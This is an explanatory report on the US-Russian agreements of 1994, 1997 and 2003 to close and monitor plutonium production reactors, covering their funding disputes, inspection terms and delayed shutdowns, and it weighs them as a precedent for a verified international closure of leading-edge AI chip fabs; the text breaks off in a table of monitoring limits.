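# Verified shutdown of US and Russian plutonium production reactors as a precedent for closing chip fabs

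## The plutonium reactors, the chip fabs and the argument from one to the other

A plutonium production reactor is a nuclear reactor built mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The United States ran 14 of them during the Cold War and the Soviet Union ran 13. On 23 September 1997, the American and Russian governments signed the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement (the 1997 agreement) in Moscow. Each promised to keep its closed reactors closed and to let the other check. Three of the Russian reactors were still running because they also supplied heat and electricity to cities in Siberia. Russia promised to stop producing weapon-grade plutonium in them by the end of 2000. They did not shut down until 2008 and 2010.

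A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. The most advanced fabs make the processors for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. Some people who think these models are dangerous want governments to close the fabs, or change what they make, by international agreement. One worry is that a rival would sign and then cheat. The reactors are relevant because two rivals stopped making a strategic material at known plants and let each other's inspectors in.

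### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. Each split releases heat and two or more neutrons, some of which split other uranium-235 nuclei and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and becomes uranium-239, which decays over a few days, first into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel, including those that only make electricity.

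Operators making plutonium for weapons take the fuel out of the reactor sooner than other operators do, because plutonium-239 keeps absorbing neutrons for as long as it stays in. The US National Academies put the likelihood that a slow neutron will split a plutonium-239 nucleus at 748 barns, and the likelihood that it will be captured without splitting the nucleus at 269 barns (a barn is a unit of area used to express how likely a nuclear reaction is). Of every hundred slow neutrons that plutonium-239 absorbs, then, about 74 split a nucleus and about 26 turn one into plutonium-240. Further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The plutonium in the fuel is therefore nearly pure plutonium-239 at first and becomes more mixed the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

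Weapon designers dislike the mixture. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, and the neutrons it releases can set off the chain reaction too early, making the explosion smaller and less predictable. The heavier isotopes also bring more radiation and heat. The material can still be used in a bomb, and the United States announced in 1977 that it had exploded a device made from "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962. But the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* points out that the label covered a much wider range in 1962 than it does now, and that the plutonium in that test may have been fairly close to weapon-grade.

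There are two common ways to draw the line. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines weapon-grade plutonium as at least 90 percent plutonium-239. The Australian office follows the US Department of Energy and allows no more than 7 percent plutonium-240, which is a slightly stricter test. Either way, the operators' means of control is burn-up, the heat that a ton of fuel has given off by the time it leaves the reactor. The Australian office's figures, in gigawatt-days per ton, show how far apart weapons production and power production lie:

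| Reactor type | Burn-up at 7% plutonium-240 | Burn-up in normal power operation | Plutonium-239 as a share of plutonium after normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-cooled, graphite | 1.0 | 3.6 | 77.9% |
| Pressurized heavy-water | 1.6 | 7.5 | 66.4% |
| RBMK (the Chernobyl type) | 2.0 | 20.0 | 50.2% |
| Pressurized water | 4.8 | 33.0 | 56.0% |

A civilian reactor can accidentally produce plutonium at or near weapons grade. In the early 1970s, leaking fuel rods forced an American utility to unload the whole first core of its Dresden-2 power reactor early. The core contained a few hundred kilograms of plutonium that was 89 to 95 percent plutonium-239.

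The Siberian reactors kept burn-up low by design. Each core was a huge block of graphite with 2,700 vertical channels, and a typical channel held a stack of 70 uranium slugs in thin aluminum jackets, with cooling water running past them. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who worked on the problem in the White House, and Matthew Bunn report in *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors* that the slugs stayed in the core for only a few months and that each reactor discharged about 1,000 tons of them a year. At the licensed power of 1,600 megawatts, that gives a burn-up of no more than about 0.6 gigawatt-days per ton, well under the limit for any type in the table.

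At this point the plutonium is still inside the used fuel, and there is very little of it. If three reactors made a total of 1.2 tons a year, which is GAO's upper figure, each ton of discharged uranium held roughly 400 grams. A second plant has to dissolve the slugs in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reprocessing this fuel was hard to put off because the aluminum jackets begin to leak after about a year under water, and the uranium metal inside corrodes and can catch fire on contact with air. The water chemistry in the Siberian storage ponds could not be controlled well enough to prevent this. So as long as the reactors heated the cities on their old fuel, they also added separated weapon-grade plutonium to the Russian stockpile, whether or not the government wanted more.

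### Fourteen American reactors and thirteen Soviet ones

Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors* lists nine of the 14 American reactors at Hanford in Washington State and the other five at Savannah River in South Carolina. All 14 had stopped by 1989. Of the 13 Soviet reactors, five were at Seversk and three at Zheleznogorsk, both closed cities in Siberia, and five were at the Mayak complex in the Urals. The article counts only eight for Russia because it leaves out Mayak. Russia had stopped ten of the 13 by 1992.

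That left two reactors at Seversk, which dated from 1965 and 1968, and one at Zheleznogorsk, which dated from 1964. Nearly 300,000 people relied on them for heat where winter temperatures can fall to minus 40. GAO estimated that the three together made enough plutonium each year for about 300 weapons. In a 1997 fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), the White House had put their capacity at one and a half tons a year, a quarter more than GAO's later figure. The figures may differ because, according to von Hippel and Bunn, the Russian safety regulator was by then limiting the reactors to less than 80 percent of their former power.

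### How a fab makes a chip

A leading-edge fab runs the most advanced manufacturing processes in commercial use. It starts with wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across, and builds transistors and then many levels of copper wiring on them, layer by layer. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects one layer of the chip's design onto the resist from a plate called a mask. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. Other machines implant charged atoms to adjust how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of patterned layers and many hundreds of steps, and a wafer spends roughly three months in the fab.

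The hardest step is printing the finest patterns. Leading-edge fabs do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for its optics, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist. The production reactors had no equivalent dependence, because each superpower could build graphite reactors from its own resources, and did so in secret.

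A finished wafer yields perhaps sixty large processors, but each must be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an AI accelerator. HBM consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. These chips come from different fabs, belonging mostly to different companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a common base, with thousands of fine connections between them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does much of this packaging itself, and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE do some of the rest. An accelerator therefore passes through at least three kinds of plant, whereas weapon-grade plutonium needed two, the reactor and the reprocessing works. An agreement could in principle apply to any of them.

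What a reactor makes depends on its fuel and how long the fuel stays in, and the 1997 plan for monitoring converted reactors relied on checking both. In a fab, the masks determine the product, so the same machines can print a phone processor one week and an AI processor the next, with no difference visible from outside the building.

### Who runs leading-edge fabs

Chipmakers name their processes in nanometers, though the numbers have long ceased to measure anything on the chip. The newest generation in volume production in late 2026 is the one sold as 2-nanometer, or as 18A in Intel's case. Three companies run it:

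- TSMC, in Taiwan, which began volume production at the end of 2025. It also has fabs in Arizona, which started on an older generation.
- Samsung, in South Korea.
- Intel, in the United States, with its main 18A fab in Arizona.

Two other companies are close enough to the leading edge to be relevant. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, has a pilot line in Hokkaido and plans volume production for 2027. SMIC, in China, makes chips a few years behind the most advanced ones without EUV machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. A strict definition of leading-edge would probably exclude SMIC, but it is China's main source of domestically made AI processors, and Washington would have little interest in an agreement that left its fabs running.

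The definition also causes problems at TSMC. AI accelerators tend to be made on a process a generation or so behind the newest, because phone chips get the newest lines first. Nvidia's recent designs use TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometer processes. An agreement that covered only the latest generation would miss most of the production it was meant to stop, so the drafters would have to include older processes and more plants.

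Production is even more concentrated than the list suggests. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

### The argument

No author seems to have argued directly from the 1997 agreement to the closure of fabs. Making the argument requires combining two literatures, one on how governments ended plutonium production and one on how they might verify limits on AI.

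Writing on AI governance makes many nuclear comparisons, but most are not between fabs and plutonium production reactors. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing hardware with uranium because both require heavy capital investment and lead to products with safe and harmful uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, with chips as the input that is difficult to make. In these comparisons, the data center corresponds to the enrichment plant and the fab roughly to the uranium mine. That is a poor guide to closing fabs, because nuclear arms control focused on enrichment plants, reactors and weapons, and far less on mines. If the fab is compared with a production reactor instead, it corresponds to the plant whose product the parties want to stop.

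*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the longest study of nuclear verification as a model for AI, also does not cover the reactors. It reviews nonproliferation treaties, the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, and the nuclear test bans, but not the 1997 agreement. Its proposals concern tracking and inspecting chips while production continues.

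Closing fabs is mentioned briefly elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "Verifiably shut down fabs" among possible measures and suggests checking by satellite images and electricity monitoring. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, goes further and calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Neither bases its argument on the reactors.

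The argument has five premises. In them, "closing" a plant means either shutting it down with its equipment in place or removing the equipment it cannot run without, and "converting" it means keeping it running to make a different product.

1. Two rivals closed named plants that made a strategic material, and each could check that the other's plants stayed closed.
2. Civilian dependence on some of those plants delayed their closure but did not prevent it.
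3. Leading-edge fabs are also few, large and hard to hide.
4. Inspectors could check the closure or conversion of fabs by means comparable to those they used on the reactors.
5. The states concerned could come to want it.

If all five hold, rival governments could close or convert their leading-edge fabs, and each could have good grounds for believing that the others had done so. This conclusion is only that such closures are possible, not that they are likely or wise. A single historical case could not support a stronger conclusion, because one success does not show how often further attempts would work.

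The premises are not equally well supported. The record supports the one about named plants, but every American reactor and ten of the thirteen Russian ones had already stopped when the two governments signed the agreement. For those 24 reactors, the agreement was a promise not to restart. It is therefore better evidence that rivals can keep plants closed than that they can get each other to close them. The three reactors that were still running, which closed eight to ten years late, are the real test of whether rivals can do the latter, and the only evidence for the premise about civilian dependence.

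Opinions differ sharply on whether fabs are few and hard to hide. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of a 2025 book that argues for halting work on superhuman AI, holds that stopping the production of new AI chips would be "simple", and that fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers would be enough to rule out a secret supply chain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* replies in effect that the concentration is temporary, since Chinese firms have every economic reason to catch up and skills only slightly below the best are already spreading. Both could be right about different decades. As of late 2026 there are still few leading-edge fabs, and it is hard to see how anyone could equip a new one without ASML noticing. But a treaty would have to last, and over time fabs would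 become more numerous and easier to hide.

A plant's size is also a weaker safeguard against concealment than it looks. The Soviet Union put the Zheleznogorsk reactors in a cavern some 250 meters under a mountain, beside a city that appeared on no public map until 1992. Those reactors gave off 1,600 megawatts of heat each. A large fab draws perhaps one to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, about as much as many data centers and industrial plants. By 1997 the secrecy no longer mattered for the reactors, because Russia had disclosed their locations and inspectors only had to confirm that the named ones stayed shut. Finding secret plants is a separate problem, and Baker's review warns that an international inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

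The premise that both kinds of shutdown can be checked by comparable means is the most technical, and the least worked out for fabs. Most existing proposals assume that the fab is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes using inspectors and cameras in fabs to look for unauthorized production, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt the making of AI chips only where nobody could track them. An idle fab should be easier to check than a running one, as is true of reactors. A fab converted to making other chips would be harder to check than an idle one, because what it makes depends on which masks it uses.

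The premise about willingness is the weakest on present evidence. When Russia signed in 1997, it had far more plutonium than it could use, so its military lost little by giving up new production. No government with access to leading-edge fabs has more AI chips than it wants. The premise requires only that states could come to want closure, but the reactor case does not show a state wanting to end production of something it still valued.

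Even a completely successful shutdown would limit only new supply. Closing a reactor does nothing about plutonium already in store, which in Russia's case was nearly all of it. According to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024), only 15 of Russia's 128 tons came from the last three reactors' fuel that was reprocessed from 1997 on. Closing fabs would likewise leave existing accelerators running in data centers, but that stock would shrink much faster. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas AI chips typically last only a few years. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* notes this short lifespan in explaining why a treaty should be stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A stock of accelerators that nobody could replenish would dwindle within a decade or so.

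## What the 1994, 1997 and 2003 agreements required

In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed that Russia would close its last three operating plutonium production reactors. In 1997 they agreed that Russia would convert the reactors instead, and in 2003 they went back to closing them. The promise not to restart closed reactors dated from the 1994 agreement and caused little argument. Nearly all the bargaining was about the three Russian reactors, which were still heating cities, and most of that was about money.

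### The 1994 agreement

Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the first agreement in Washington on 23 June 1994. The full text, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, has three articles and an annex that lists the reactors by name. Article I required all the listed reactors to "permanently cease operations no later than the year 2000" and barred those that had already stopped from restarting.

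Article II barred both countries from using plutonium in weapons if the listed reactors produced it after the agreement entered into force. The ban covered the years in which the three Siberian reactors would still be running, so a late closure would add to Russia's stock of plutonium but not to its supply for warheads. The parties gave themselves six months to work out how to check compliance with the ban, but set no such deadline for working out how to check the shutdowns.

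Either country could withdraw on one year's written notice, but the ban on weapon use would still apply to plutonium the reactors had made while the agreement was in force. An agreement on fabs could copy this clause for chips made during its term.

The agreement's weak point was the energy supply. Article I required the parties only to adopt "agreed steps", on the understanding that replacement sources of heat and electricity should be ready on the same schedule as the shutdowns. It did not specify any power plants, the amount of funding or who would provide it.

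### The dispute over who would pay

In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin committed Russia to ending plutonium production by 2000, mainly in response to domestic worries about reactor safety and foreign worries about plutonium. *Stemming Russia's Plutonium Tide* (Perry 1997), which draws on interviews and unclassified government documents, describes slow progress until the US Congress amended the defense bill for fiscal year 1994. The amendment, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, withheld $75 million for a plutonium store near Mayak. The money could be released before Russia stopped separating weapon-grade plutonium, provided the secretary of state certified that Russia had committed itself to stopping and was taking "all practical steps" to do so as early as possible.

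The amendment got results quickly. On 16 March 1994 the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, signed a protocol in anticipation of a formal agreement and inspections of each side's production plants. In it, Russia proposed to end production within one year of having an alternative source of energy. The secretary of state certified the next day that Russia had met Markey's conditions. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Russia Agrees to Close Reactors, End Production of Plutonium*, was fair, but the promise depended on power plants that nobody had agreed to pay for. By certifying Russia's compliance, Washington had also given up its leverage three months before the two governments signed the formal agreement.

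In the protocol, the United States offered to help Russia find financing for a study of gas turbines near Seversk and attract international lenders to a half-built coal plant near Zheleznogorsk. It would consider taking part in core conversion only if Russia found the money. Russia wanted firm assurances of funding, either from the United States or from lenders with American backing. Lenders had good reason to hesitate. Russian utilities charged customers only a fraction of what the energy cost, so it was hard to see how a loan from the World Bank, for example, would be repaid.

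The two governments also disagreed about what to build. Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, wanted new nuclear reactors, which a joint study later priced at $1 billion to $3 billion. American officials preferred coal or gas plants, at $700 million to $1 billion, and thought nuclear plants would take too long to build. Even the lowest of these figures was more than nine times the sum that Markey's amendment had withheld.

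Perry observes that the June 1994 agreement set out clearly what the Americans expected on shutdown but left out the funding commitment that the Russians wanted. Article III allowed Russia to wait, because the agreement would take effect only when the two countries exchanged diplomatic notes confirming that each had completed its own procedures. They never exchanged the notes, so the agreement never took effect.

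Talks on inspection failed soon afterwards for related reasons. In August 1994 Russia said it would not allow compliance measures until there was progress on funding and a separate agreement on exchanging classified data. Negotiators still nearly finished a set of inspection rules, but in December Russia halted the talks, citing the lack of an agreement on classified data. The Americans then offered to study nuclear replacement plants, which Minatom had been asking for, but the inspection talks stayed on hold.

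GAO attributes the failure of the 1994 agreement to the question of who would pay. The White House later blamed the lack of an alternative energy plan for the region. The two explanations overlap, because planners in both cities had begun work on fossil-fuel plants by the end of the Cold War but had no one to pay for them.

The deadlock broke when the two governments turned to core conversion, which was cheaper than building replacement power plants. In October 1994 Russia announced that it would no longer turn newly separated plutonium into metal for weapons, and its defense ministry stopped paying Minatom for the material. By April 1995, on one estimate, the organizations that ran the reactors were receiving 20 percent less than the cost of operating them. Mikhailov became less attached to replacement plants and more interested in core conversion, which would bring in American money sooner.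 A joint study finished in December 1995 put the cost of conversion at about $160 million, and the following month the two ministers agreed to go ahead. The governments had still not resolved who should pay a billion dollars for new power plants. Conversion seemed to make that decision unnecessary, but they faced it again when conversion failed.

### Which reactors the agreement covered

The 1994 annex names 13 reactors in each country:

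| Site | Reactors named in the 1994 annex | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ozersk (the Mayak complex), Russia | A, IR-AI, AV-1, AV-2, AV-3 | 5 |
| Seversk, Russia | I-1, I-2, ADE-3, ADE-4, ADE-5 | 5 |
| Zheleznogorsk, Russia | AD, ADE-1, ADE-2 | 3 |
| Hanford, United States | B, C, D, DR, F, H, KE, KW, N | 9 |
| Savannah River, United States | C, L, P, R | 4 |

ADE-4, ADE-5 and ADE-2 were the three reactors still running. The Russian list is complete, but the American list omits the K reactor, one of five production reactors at Savannah River. (The KE and KW reactors on the list are at Hanford.) By contrast, the 1997 White House fact sheet counts 14 American reactors.

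The annex does not explain why K was left out, but the likely reason is tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear warheads. Half of it decays about every 12 years, so a country with warheads must keep replacing it. Savannah River's reactors made tritium as well as plutonium, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) had chosen K as its reserve source. DOE stopped the reactor in 1988, ran it again briefly in 1992 after extensive repairs, and put it on standby in 1993. Under the 1994 agreement, a listed reactor that had stopped could not restart for any purpose. Listing K would therefore have prevented the United States from using it as a reserve source of tritium. DOE gave up on K in the mid-1990s, which would explain how the White House could count it with the others in 1997.

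The White House date for the last American shutdown, 1989, is therefore right for plutonium production but not quite right for reactor operation. The omission also matters for fabs, because a government that agrees in principle to close a class of plants may still leave one off the list if it has a second use. A fab that makes military chips as well as chips for AI accelerators would be an obvious candidate for such an exemption.

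### The 1997 agreement

The 1997 agreement entered into force on the day Gore and Chernomyrdin signed it, so neither side could delay it afterwards by withholding a diplomatic note. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists its legal basis as Article II of the US Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. As an executive agreement, it did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, which made it quick to conclude. But Congress still controlled the money for core conversion, and deadlines for closing or converting a plant are hard to meet without funding.

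As in 1994, neither country could restart a closed reactor, but each could now install seals and other monitoring equipment at the other's reactors and come back to check them. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors* notes that a detailed annex covered the verification measures, whereas the 1994 text had only promised to develop procedures later.

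The 1997 agreement was more lenient on the three operating reactors than the 1994 agreement it replaced. Russia had to modify them by 31 December 2000 so that they no longer made weapon-grade plutonium. After that it could run them until "the end of their normal lifetimes", as the fact sheet reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy puts it, with allowance for safety. Estimates of when that would be varied. In 1997 Perry put it at about 2010. When GAO asked a few years later, Russian officials in Moscow also said 2010, but the managers at Seversk thought repairs and further safety work could keep their reactors running until 2014, and DOE had documents suggesting 2024. Russia could have complied fully with the 1997 agreement and still run all three reactors long after the 1994 agreement would have closed them.

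Russia again promised not to use new plutonium in weapons, and American monitors could check containers of it in storage. During 1996 the two sides had argued about which plutonium counted as new. The Americans wanted to include everything produced after Russia's announcement of October 1994, while the Russians wanted to count only what was produced after signature. They settled on all plutonium that Russia separated from these reactors' fuel in 1997 or later, which included material produced since the beginning of 1995. The agreement's estimate of the total was between 4.5 and 9 tons, but the actual total was about 15 because the reactors ran for much longer than assumed. The ban on weapon use had no upper limit, so it also covered the extra six tons.

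Fuel for the converted reactors would contain highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, and Russia would declare each year how much it had used. Russia could not put any uranium recovered from the used fuel back into weapons. All these duties on new plutonium and uranium applied only to Russia, because the United States had no production reactors operating.

Russia had to stop making "non-reactor grade plutonium", a term defined in Article III of the agreement. The White House called it weapon-grade plutonium in its public statements, but the two terms are not obviously equivalent. Read literally, "non-reactor grade" covers everything purer than the plutonium from ordinary power reactors, including mixtures that fall just short of weapon-grade, so an operator could not escape the ban by leaving the fuel in the reactor a little longer. The two governments' 2000 agreement on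 disposing of surplus plutonium defined weapon-grade as no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, which is at least about 91 percent plutonium-239 if there are no other isotopes. An inspector with the right instrument can test a sample against that ratio. Drafters of an agreement on fabs would need an equally measurable way to separate the chips they wanted to stop from those they wanted to allow.

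A Joint Implementation and Compliance Commission, with members from both governments, was to oversee these requirements, resolve problems and consider further measures. The published summary does not mention an outside arbitrator, and two parties perhaps had little need for one. An agreement on leading-edge fabs would have several more parties, especially if it included the countries that supply the equipment and materials, and would need more than two co-chairs.

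The summary also omits how long the agreement would last and how a party could leave. The 1994 text explicitly covered withdrawal, as did the aid agreement that Russia and the United States signed on the same day in 1997.

### Aid against milestones

The aid agreement, between the US Department of Defense and Minatom, was meant to pay for core conversion. The US government had taken most of a year to decide which department would run the project. Congress put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge in 1996 because a DOE laboratory had worked with the Russians on the idea from the beginning. Mikhailov also preferred DOE, but White House staff gave the project to the Pentagon. As a compromise, the two departments agreed in December 1996 that the Pentagon would ask Congress for the money and DOE would give technical advice for a year. Perry thought these disputes helped slow the renegotiation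 of the 1994 agreement.

NTI's *Agreement Between DOD and Minatom Concerning Modification of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk Plutonium* (1997) gives the full text. It tied money to progress in four ways:

- The Pentagon committed itself to no more than $10 million at first. Any increase needed a written amendment. In a side letter it said that it intended to provide up to $70 million more, out of a total cost of about $150 million.
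- Aid would arrive step by step, against detailed milestones that both sides had agreed in writing.
- American auditors could examine the use of the aid, and all the records, up to three times a year on 30 days' notice. This right continued for three years after the agreement ended.
- If Minatom missed a milestone, or the Pentagon failed to deliver the agreed support, either could demand consultations, which had to begin within 30 days. If they had not agreed after another 180 days, either could suspend the work until they did.

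These terms were sensible for a donor worried about waste. The Pentagon could stop paying if the work was not being done, and Minatom could stop work if the money did not come. But suspension would have left the reactors running unmodified and still making weapon-grade plutonium, so the United States could punish a delay only by prolonging it. Russia would have lost the aid but kept its heat and electricity.

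The aid agreement required the parties to convert the reactors within its framework, so the most difficult promise in the main agreement depended on an agreement that either side could suspend. The aid agreement also ran for four years at most, until September 2001, less than nine months after the deadline for conversion.

### The 2003 amendment

Russia had converted none of the reactors when the deadline passed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown* attributes this to rising costs, Russia's financial troubles and bureaucratic delay on both sides. A reassessment also found that core conversion would probably make the reactors less safe, and that the highly enriched fuel in the new cores might be a bigger proliferation risk. In 2001 the two governments agreed to replace the reactors with fossil-fuel plants.

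The United States and Russia signed three documents in Vienna on 12 March 2003, all of which took effect on signature. Hathaway and colleagues list them: an amendment to the 1997 agreement, an amendment to the memorandum that accompanied it, and a new agreement between DOE and Minatom to replace the Pentagon's. The United States would now pay to rebuild one plant at Seversk and build another at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would run and fuel the plants, and would shut down and decommission the reactors at its own expense. In a press release reprinted in Acronym Institute's *US-Russia Agreement on Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdowns, March 12*, DOE justified the expense by saying that the reactors had about 15 years of life left and could make another 25 tons of plutonium in that time. That would be nearly 1.7 tons a year, well above GAO's figure of up to 1.2 tons.

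The amended agreement contained two tests for when the reactors had to close. One was a date: the end of 2005 for Seversk and the end of 2006 for Zheleznogorsk. The other was the supply of replacement energy. GAO gives the amounts, in gigacalories of steam per hour and megawatts of electricity:

| Site | Replacement steam capacity, up to | Replacement electrical capacity, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Seversk (two reactors) | 1,560 Gcal per hour | 235 MW |
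| Zheleznogorsk (one reactor) | 660 Gcal per hour | 117 MW |

The shutdown dates were inconsistent with the energy test from the start. Reports of the signing already gave 2008 and 2011 as the years in which the new plants would be ready, and Russian officials repeatedly said that they would not shut down a reactor before then. In practice only the energy test counted, and GAO urged DOE to have the dates changed.

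GAO also complained that the agreement did not specify the steps in a shutdown, how long they would take, or what a new plant needed to get its license. It feared that this would leave room for delay and pointed to other projects in Russia that had gone wrong because their agreements were vague. In one, the Pentagon had spent $96 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel before learning that Russia had used the fuel in its space program. The State Department replied that GAO was making too much of the dates but agreed that they should be revised.

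The State Department's confidence proved justified. The governments moved the Seversk deadline to the end of 2008, and Bunnell, in *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed*, reports that Russia shut down ADE-4 in April of that year and ADE-5 in June, both more than six months early. ADE-2 at Zheleznogorsk followed in 2010. All three closed long after the originally promised date of 2000, but once the replacement heat supply was nearly ready, Russia did not look for reasons to keep them running. This suggests that a fab agreement should tie the closing date to something the parties can observe, such as a replacement plant reaching a stated output, and that the drafters should expect any accompanying calendar date to slip.

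### Is the agreement still in force?

The agreement continued after the last reactor closed, because the promise not to restart a reactor has no natural end and the stored plutonium still had to be monitored. NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*, a 2009 page from the DOE agency that carries out the agreement for the United States, describes monitoring of the closed reactors and the stored plutonium as continuing. The joint commission also remained in place after the last closure. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *U.S.-Russia Plutonium Agreement Plaque*, a catalogue entry for a souvenir of a 1998 monitoring visit to Hanford, records that Dan Fenstermacher, a State Department official, became the commission's American co-chair in December 2012.

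That is good evidence of about 15 years of working cooperation, but it does not establish whether the agreement is still in force in 2026 or whether inspectors still visit. Relations between the two countries have become far worse since 2012, and their separate agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium has collapsed, although that did not automatically end this one. The evidence suggests that cooperation lasted while both governments still wanted it, but it would be unsafe to cite the reactors as proof that mutual inspection can survive a breakdown in relations.

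## How the closed reactors were checked

A shutdown is verified if another party has evidence besides the owner's word that the plant has stopped, and can detect a restart before it makes a difference. The owner may still be physically able to restart the plant. The White House set this standard in a 1997 fact sheet, reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy, that said monitoring equipment would give assurance that nobody could restart the closed reactors "without detection".

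A declaration alone falls short of a verified shutdown because outsiders may be unable to check it. In 1989, as Perry recounts, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons, but foreign governments had no right to visit the plants to check. A plant on standby has stopped, but its owner keeps it ready to run. An inspector can confirm that it is idle, but has to return more often because it could restart sooner. Hanford's N reactor stopped in 1987, and DOE kept it on standby for several years before retiring it.

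Dismantling a plant goes further than verification requires. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* gives the example of South Africa, which in 1990 shut down the plant that had enriched uranium for its bombs. In September 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported that South Africa had removed the units that enriched uranium to high levels. After that, inspectors had to watch for signs that the plant was being rebuilt, rather than restarted.

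The IAEA calls a plant "shutdown" if it still contains nuclear material and could restart, and "closed-down" if the material has gone but the plant is not yet decommissioned. For inspection purposes, a plant counts as decommissioned once the owner has removed or disabled the essential equipment and the plant can no longer hold or process nuclear material. The agency keeps a list of essential equipment for each type of plant. Inspectors stop coming only when they have confirmed that the critical items on the list are gone and have accounted for any leftover material.

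### How early is early enough?

How often a closed plant must be checked depends on how long a restart would take and how much the plant could produce before the next visit. According to the panel, a production reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor running at 1,600 megawatts, the licensed power of the last three Siberian reactors, makes about 1.6 kilograms a day.

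If monitors visit once a year, the owner could start repairing the reactor the day after they leave. If the repairs take six months, the reactor could run for another six before the next visit, and its fuel would then contain about 290 kilograms of plutonium. The United States has said that 4 kilograms is enough for a nuclear explosive, so this would supply about 70 weapons.

It would also be about 0.2 percent of Russia's 128 tons. The owner would still have to reprocess the fuel, which takes time and is hard to hide at a known plant. So yearly visits could be frequent enough for two countries with huge stockpiles, even though they would allow a violation that sounds alarming. Yearly visits would be less reassuring in North Korea, which reportedly declared only 37 kilograms of separated plutonium in 2007. Its small reactor at Yongbyon can make roughly 6 kilograms a year, about a sixth of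 that stock.

### The access disputes of 1994 and 1995

The American and Russian governments took several years to agree on who could visit which reactors. In March 1994 their energy ministers accepted inspections in principle, but officials at Minatom argued that Russia already had the world's largest stocks of weapons material, so it made little sense to spend money keeping more of it out of Russian weapons.

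In November 1994 O'Leary, the American energy secretary, authorized her staff to propose an exchange of visits in which Russians would see closed American reactors and Americans would see the three Siberian reactors that were still running. Russia refused access to the running reactors and offered similar closed ones instead. This offer was reciprocal, since the United States had no running production reactors to show, but the Americans would have learned nothing from it about the three reactors that worried them.

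Technical cooperation got around the problem. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory near Hanford, were already discussing modifications to the Siberian reactors. Pacific Northwest presented data on Hanford's reactors at a workshop there in late 1994, and Kurchatov provided data on its own running reactors at a workshop in Moscow a few months later. In June 1995 O'Leary and Mikhailov signed a statement that provided for Americans to visit the running reactors and Russians to visit Savannah River. That August the two laboratories agreed to keep each other's unclassified but commercially sensitive data confidential.

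Perry credits O'Leary's rejected proposal with showing that Washington was serious about meeting Russian concerns. Money probably mattered at least as much, because by mid-1995 the visits were helping to prepare a project that would bring American funds to the reactors, which gave Minatom a reason to let the visitors in. The closed reactors were the easier part of the bargain throughout.

### What the monitors could do

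Under the 1997 agreement, each country could visit each of the other's closed reactors once a year. The panel gives the limits on the size of the effort:

| | Longest stay | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| First year, at each reactor | 5 days | 30 person-days |
| Later years, at each site | 4 days | 16 person-days |

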